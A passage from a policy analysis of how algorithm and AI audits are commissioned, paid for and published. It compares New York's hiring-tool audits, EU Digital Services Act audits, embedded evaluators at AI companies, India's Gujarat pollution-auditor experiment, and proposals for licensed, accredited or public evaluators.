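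The comptroller's staff also repeated some of DCWP's work. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, they reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas DCWP had found one. Employers may have had good explanations for some of these, but so large a gap is hard to attribute to differences of opinion. The comptroller was testing DCWP and did not recalculate the private auditors' ratios.

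DCWP has committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More active inspections would help, since a complaint-based system cannot work well when applicants don't know that software rejected them. But the penalties are modest. An employer pays up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. A month of use without an audit could cost up to $44,000, which may do little to deter a large company that thinks an inspection is unlikely.

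### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the systems that recommend posts. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also study the risks their services create for society, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.

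The act's rules on auditors are stricter than New York's. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months after it. The fee may not depend on the result, and no auditor may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The ban on later work is particularly useful because it weakens the incentive to be lenient in the hope of a consulting contract.

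Still, 12 months is short when a platform keeps using the advice. For example, a consultancy that finished redesigning a video platform's complaints system in January 2025 could begin auditing the platform in February 2026, when the platform would probably still be using that system. The ban is also limited to related services, so a firm can audit a platform's recommendations while advising the same company on tax.

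Big Four firms carried out most of the first audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. FTI Consulting, however, audited X, and the AI company Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. The Big Four could put many people on a job at once, but their other business with technology companies must have made the 12-month rule harder to meet.

Some of the duties legislators wrote are too general to serve as audit criteria. A platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks, for example, so an auditor examining its recommendation system has to decide how much harmful material a teenager may see before the measures stop being effective. The European Commission's audit rules require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor can reject a benchmark but then needs a better one and the data to apply it, so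 an auditor short of time may accept the platform's.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. In the first round, auditors reached negative conclusions about several platforms. Unless the overall opinion is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend improvements and set a deadline for them. The platform has one month to adopt a report on what it will do, and can refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead.

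It must then publish both documents within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential passages from the public version, but the Commission and the national regulator get the full text. The EU has done better than most at requiring disclosure. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) criticises lawmakers for not always making organisations disclose audit reports, which leaves the public knowing little about how auditors work.

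The Commission, not the auditor, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and it relies on its own investigations. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for its paid "verified" badges and its advertisement register. The Commission had published its preliminary findings on both in July 2024, months before the first audit reports became public, so an audit cannot have prompted the case. Audits may be more useful for finding smaller faults that the Commission would never have time to investigate.

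### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

New York's auditors mostly work from records that employers or vendors give them. By contrast, Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Their tasks include attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards, and checking "alignment", meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

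Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It built forecasting tools for Britain's National Health Service during the Covid-19 pandemic and has tested AI models for the British government's AI Security Institute. Few consultancies have this much experience working with government. But if a government now hired Faculty to advise it on whether to trust Claude, Anthropic would be paying the adviser's parent company.

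Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, enough to employ 1,000 people at an assumed cost of $400,000 each, although some of the money may go on software and training. Investors evidently saw the deal as good for business, as Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

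Accenture already did a lot of business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and its largest deployment yet of its programming tool, Claude Code. The companies were also developing products for banks, healthcare and government, including AI agents to guide citizens through public services. Accenture offers its clients a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and a cybersecurity platform it launched with Anthropic.

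This is a closer tie than an auditor normally has with a client. Accenture's consultants sell Claude, so a bad report from Faculty would lose them business. But Accenture's clients would blame it if Claude failed in a hospital or a bank, so it also has a reason to look hard for faults and get Anthropic to fix them, though much less reason to publish them.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better but said that neither exists yet. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It argued that these evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it, because it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

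On the day of the announcement, more than 100 experts proposed such standards in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. The letter does not mention Accenture, but the company would be very unlikely to meet the last condition.

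Accenture might meet Anthropic's own standard for independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only about 0.3% of its revenue. By that measure, a large consultancy is more independent than a small non-profit with one large client. However, the partners who run Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic may depend on Anthropic almost completely.

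The forum's condition also suits some of the people who proposed it. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of research organisations, several of which evaluate AI models, and a rule against commercial ties would exclude large consultancies that compete with them. The forum also has its own standard, AEF-1, which some evaluators have begun to use, so consultancies are not the only assessors who write rules for their own market.

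### What embedded evaluators have been able to publish

In October Anthropic gave similar access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR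 was assessing. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

The same day, METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's August assessment of the danger from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had set that threshold itself, and METR could question how the company had applied it but could not make the company act on its findings.

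METR had less control over a third text, its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) explains that it did this work under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. Working unpaid removes one source of pressure, but a company that controls access and can edit the report has other ways to apply it. METR at least described the terms at the top of the page.

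OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of firms but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Under unusually detailed terms, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also leave a true and damaging account unpublished if only one employee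 knew about it.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, and publish some findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Non-profit evaluators have critics too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between AI companies, charities inspired by effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and the organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities, which fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, Rajiv Dattani of AIUC, which certified one of KPMG's AI agents, sits on METR's board and used to advise Transluce.

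Bak-Coleman raises a fair question about public trust when he asks how people would react if charities connected to BP and Shell paid for the inspectors of oil companies. His map shows relationships but no case in which one changed a finding, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against such influence. The links are also weaker than Accenture's, because a shared donor does not usually lose money when an evaluator publishes one unfavorable report. But in a small field where most people have worked together, they may share assumptions about which risks deserve attention.

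### What happens after a bad result

| | New York City | Digital Services Act | Evaluators at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the criteria | City officials set the ratios, auditors decide much of the rest | EU legislators, with benchmarks from platforms and auditors | Anthropic set the risk threshold that METR reviewed, and no common standard exists |
| Who pays | Employer or vendor | Platform | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR tested Mythos 5.2 unpaid |
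| What the public sees | Ratios and a summary of the data | Audit report and the platform's response, minus confidential passages | METR's conclusions, with much of the evidence redacted |
| What a bad result requires | Nothing, under this law | Recommendations and a written response within a month | Nothing, beyond what Anthropic chooses to do |

So far, auditors with more access to evidence have been able to publish less of it. A New York applicant can recalculate an employer's impact ratio from the published table but learns almost nothing about how the tool works. METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal evidence but could show readers only a little of it. The EU partly addresses this problem by sending the unredacted report to a regulator, who can check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic's arrangement does not include an equivalent review by a public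 body.

The consequences also differ across the three arrangements. DCWP can fine an employer for having no audit, but not for a ratio of 0.70, so an employer that expects an embarrassing figure may be better off deciding that the law doesn't cover its software. A platform that gets a negative opinion must explain itself in writing, and the Commission can investigate if the explanation is poor. METR's finding about the early warning threshold concerned the most powerful technology of the three, but only the company concerned could decide how to respond.

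## Rules for choosing, paying and separating evaluators

The strongest evidence on how to make private assessors stricter comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose, paid and checked the auditors of several hundred industrial plants.

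### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to send the regulator a yearly audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, samples the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and reports the readings. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, the state recertified audit teams every two years, stopped firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors for false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

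The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
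- In the second year only, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated the measurements at a sample of plants audited under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, many only just within it. Under the new rules the figure was 23 percentage points, or 80%, lower. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported far fewer readings as compliant at plants under the new rules. Better firms volunteering for the experiment therefore can't explain the improvement.

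About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate also partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11.

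Cleaner water depended on a regulator that punished bad readings. New York's hiring law has no penalty for a poor impact ratio, so more truthful audits there might give applicants more accurate information but change little else.

### Why the parts cannot be fully separated

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. A flat fee from a central fund would not have stopped plants from looking for a lenient auditor if they could still choose their own. If nobody had re-measured the readings, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe.

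There are some clues about the separate effects. Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution from the first season, a year before accuracy affected their pay, so the other three parts had some effect without the bonuses. When the bonuses began, reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. The researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so another change at the same time could explain the rise. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent surprise re-check of their work. This is encouraging for public bodies that cannot choose the assessor but could pay for re-checks.

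The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, while two AI assessors may disagree in good faith about whether human oversight is adequate. However, a vendor can preserve the exact version of a chatbot that an assessor tested, which is impossible with wastewater that has already been discharged.

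Roughly three in ten plants in each group also filed no audit, sometimes because they said they were not eligible. Assigning the auditor didn't change that, and it wouldn't make a New York employer get an audit if the employer had decided the law didn't cover its software.

### Named authors and publicly owned criteria

The easiest remedy is to state in the framework which firm drafted each part and what related services it sells. This takes an official a few hours, but readers rarely know how much a declared interest should lower their trust in the text, so disclosure works best when someone competent reviews the parts where an interest is declared.

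If the text is publicly owned, the agency does not have to depend on the same author for every edition. But the agency then has to pay for upkeep, which is easy to forget when a project's budget ends with publication.

A government can also own its criteria and keep them secret. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the White House had no plans in August 2026 to publish its framework for vetting the most capable AI models before release, and only selected companies would know the details. Test questions should be hidden, since a company that knows them can train its model to pass, and some tests may reveal how to do harm. But a government can publish its criteria without the questions, just as a driving examiner can publish the skills a driver needs without the route. Outsiders who cannot read the criteria cannot tell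 whether those criteria are too weak or whose products they favour.

### Keeping advice and assessment apart

Lawmakers have for decades barred firms from advising and assessing the same client, notably in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. More recent rules specify how long the ban applies. The Pentagon's cybersecurity program bars firms from assessing a client they advised in the previous three years, and the EU's Digital Services Act bars them from advising a client in the 12 months before or after auditing it.

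A fixed ban on evaluating former clients is easy to enforce, but a client may keep using the firm's advice long after the ban ends. A better rule might bar the firm for as long as the client uses its work, with a minimum of a year or two. The ban should also cover the whole corporate group, since companies in India got higher credit ratings even when the advice came from a separate subsidiary of the rating agency.

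Barring firms from assessing the systems of suppliers they have advised leaves fewer assessors to choose from. If five firms can assess a hospital's scheduling system and three have advised its supplier, the other two can charge more or keep the hospital waiting. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, prefers a milder rule, in which assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start and document how they manage conflicts. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. A strict ban would presumably affect a specialist assessor less than a large consultancy, so her preference for disclosure is probably not just self-interest, though her call for minimum qualifications would help her firm.

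Framework authors need a different ban, because they can profit from clients they have never met. How long it should last depends on which advantage the public body wants to remove. If competitors move as fast as usd did with BSI's finance criteria, a six-month ban would remove most of the author's head start. But if the author wrote a criterion that makes companies buy its services, it can keep profiting from that criterion for the life of the edition. An author that expects €100,000 in profit a year over a four-year edition would lose only €50,000 of €400,000 under a six-month ban. A four-year ban would remove the incentive, but the public body would probably have to pay more for the drafting.

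Clients would rarely go without help in the meantime. EY published its guidance, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), about five weeks after six AI companies agreed with the White House to bring in outside auditors. One of the four authors is a partner in risk consulting.

Banning authors from assessing against their own frameworks makes less sense where no public money paid for the text. AIUC wrote its standard for AI agents at its own financial risk and earns its revenue from the certification built on it. Under a ban, firms might never write such standards. A public body can protect itself by making a private standard compulsory only if firms unconnected with the author can also assess against it.

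### Assigned assessors and pooled fees

Gujarat's rules could also apply to AI assessments required by a law or tender. A regulator would keep a list of qualified firms, exclude any with ties to the vendor, and pick one at random. Vendors would pay a fixed fee into a fund, which would pay the assessor.

Re-checking a sample of assessments would add little to the price. If 100 systems a year need assessment at €50,000 each, and a second team repeats part of the work on 20 of them for €20,000 each, the total is €5.4 million. Each vendor would pay €54,000 instead of €50,000, plus a share of the administrative costs.

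The practical difficulties are larger. Choosing assessors at random achieves little if only two firms can assess medical software. A vendor assigned a slow or incompetent assessor needs someone to complain to, and the office that runs the list gains considerable power over the firms on it. Vendors will also resist. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign credit rating agencies to issuers, but issuers still choose their own.

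Bonuses for accuracy worked in Gujarat because the engineers' readings were a good measure of the truth. But if an AI assessor earns more for agreeing with a second assessor, each may interpret a vague criterion the way they expect the other to, which could be leniently. This is much less of a problem for numerical criteria, such as the share of right answers.

A fund would also have to cover computing as well as salaries. An inquiry by the evaluator METR into a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units by which companies charge for use of their models. OpenAI paid for the credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). An assessor on a public salary who still needs free computing from a developer is only partly independent of that developer. Anthropic has conceded the case for pooled funding, but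 a company cannot create a pool alone.

### Britain's plan for a private market

Accreditation is a more popular remedy because it still lets vendors choose. It can keep out incompetent evaluators, but relying on it for honesty is risky. In Gujarat, the auditors who falsely passed 29% of readings were all certified by the state.

In its September 2025 roadmap, Britain's DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance, which the law firm Burges Salmon lists as registering or certifying individual professionals, certifying the assessment process, and accrediting assurance firms. DSIT chose to start with professionals and left the other two as longer-term goals. According to the roadmap, as quoted by Wiggin (2025), the market was too new to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations". That is fair, because an accreditor needs something definite to check. UKAS is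 meanwhile developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI.

Registering individual assessors does little about conflicts of interest, which mostly lie with the firm. A qualified assessor with a clean record may still have a boss who wants to sell advice to the vendor. A code of ethics could help if it required the assessor to refuse conflicted work and a professional body backed the refusal.

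A consortium was given the job of writing the code. The government launched it in June 2026 in partnership with BCS, a professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The consortium was due to produce a code of ethics and a skills framework in its first year. According to techUK, which leads the industry advisory group, BCS leads the work on building a profession and contributes expertise in certification, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute work on measurement.

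BCS has influenced the plan from the start. BCS reports in *Government launches Roadmap to Trusted Third-party AI Assurance* that its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". If the consortium recommends a professional certificate, BCS would be well placed to issue it. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by inviting competing bids to run the register.

The roadmap also came with an £11 million innovation fund. A minister told Parliament that the fund would focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy and develop new kinds of assurance. The money is for tools and methods, so vendors would still choose and pay their assessors. The OECD's catalogue entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), was up to date in July, but DSIT's website now says the roadmap was published by Keir Starmer's former government, and the new government may have other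 priorities.

DSIT supports a private market, arguing that independent firms can verify systems and supply expertise that many companies lack, which gives buyers the confidence to adopt AI and creates a new industry. techUK adds that demand already exists. Investors ask for evidence of assurance before they buy into a company, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts.

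A vendor that pays for a report wants a favourable one. Insurers are the market's best check on this, because an insurer that relies on a lenient assessor loses money when the system fails. But insurers lose money only on claims, so they have little reason to care about residents who are unlikely to sue. Public buyers would have to push for rigorous assessment themselves, by stating in the tender what the assessor must test and asking for the results.

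### Licensed verifiers in American states

Several American states are trying a model between a free market and a regulator, in which the state licenses private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations. AI companies volunteer for certification against a higher standard of care in an area such as children's safety, and in return receive some protection from lawsuits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes this model, which the advocacy group Fathom has promoted across the country.

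California's first attempt, in March 2025, offered developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system if a private body had certified the system, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The Attorney General would choose the certifying bodies. The law firm Pillsbury describes renewable three-year terms, mandatory independence from industry, and a legal defence that would fail only in cases of intentional misconduct. A later analysis from the California Legislature lists both the state's Chamber of Commerce and its Consumer Attorneys as opponents. The bill stalled in 2025.

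Legal protection makes a lenient verifier much more valuable to a company. For a company that expects to pay $1 million a year in claims, a certificate that would block 60% of them is worth $600,000 a year. If the company's system has a 70% chance of passing with a strict verifier and a 95% chance with a lenient one, choosing the lenient one is worth an extra $150,000 a year on average, which could easily exceed any difference in their fees. The protection would also stop some of the lawsuits that might have exposed the verifier's mistake.

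StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a revised bill passed in 2026 and that the governor signed it in September, along with a measure creating a state registry of AI auditors. According to Stan, the state is to certify verifiers by 2028. The California Legislature's *SB 813* gives that job to the Government Operations Agency and requires each verifier to report every year to the agency and the legislature. If those reports include pass rates, officials will be able to spot a verifier that rarely fails anyone.

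According to a California Assembly analysis, a verifier under the bill can audit a system for compliance with state law or against an "advanced safety standard". Legislators wrote the legal requirements, but the public needs to know who wrote the safety standard, because a verifier that drafts its own would be in much the same position as a credit rating agency.

Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in which verifiers assess products against standards set by the state, according to Fathom. Virginia has only ordered a study. Fathom celebrated both as progress for its model, so its press releases are a campaigner's account. Illinois went further and required an audit of AI developers. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column credited to Bramwell (2026), objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The legislature may be hoping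 that demand will create the profession, as it did in New York, where firms began auditing hiring software before anyone had agreed how to do it.

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that legislatures are too slow for AI. The Californian bill's author wanted standards from independent experts and academics "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology". Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new auditors to accounting firms. Speed is an advantage, but it also lets a verifier loosen its criteria within a month when a competitor does. Accounting firms had settled rules, clients that had to be audited and, after 2002, a strong inspector. California's verifiers will start with a licence and an annual report. The state could add what worked in Gujarat by re-checking a sample of certificates and publishing how often the second result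 differed.

California's proposed Assure Act would also put auditors inside major AI companies and bring more companies under the state's AI rules (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would write into law something that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far arranged on their own terms.

### What the White House accord leaves open

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described "multiple layers" of oversight, in which internal risk reviews are followed by outside auditors and evaluators, and then by boards that independently review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution"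 crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Desai points out that the accord does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a firm that has never worked for it or the consultancy that designed its controls.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring the auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards it may have to audit against. A company would naturally ask its new auditor to comment on the draft standards, and an experienced auditor would probably improve them. But the auditor would then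 be judging the company that chose and paid it by criteria it had helped to write. Hiring one firm to advise and another to audit would avoid this at little extra cost to companies of that size.

The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. The EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators for models that pose the most serious risks. They are exempt if the model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if they search and find no suitable evaluator. The second exception is realistic in a small field, but it gives companies a reason not to look very hard. Under both texts, the company still chooses its evaluator.

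### Public evaluators

A government can avoid the client-pays problem by testing AI itself, because its evaluators have no consulting contract to lose. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which they supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Evaluators can then see what a model can do when safeguards don't restrict it, and can test it in classified facilities. Few private firms could match that access. CAISI's Chris Fall argues that independent, rigorous testing is essential to understanding the most capable models and their implications for national security.

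A government evaluator has political superiors. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that officials at the department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division. The report does not show that anyone changed a test result, but a government that wants its AI companies to succeed has its own reason to dislike poor results.

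Secrecy makes such pressure harder to detect. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts classified AI reviews with the approval of drugs and vehicles, where the government uses some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can later examine. People who favour public evaluation usually have the drug regulator in mind. A public evaluator that publishes neither its criteria nor its results gives a city buying a chatbot less information than a private auditor's report does.

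Public evaluators are also too small to assess every system. They could instead repeat a sample of private assessments, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If private firms assess 2,000 public-sector systems a year, a 5% sample is 100 re-checks. If each re-check takes two people ten working days, the total is 2,000 person-days, or about nine full-time staff. These staff would need the right to publish their results even when the system belongs to the ministry that pays them.
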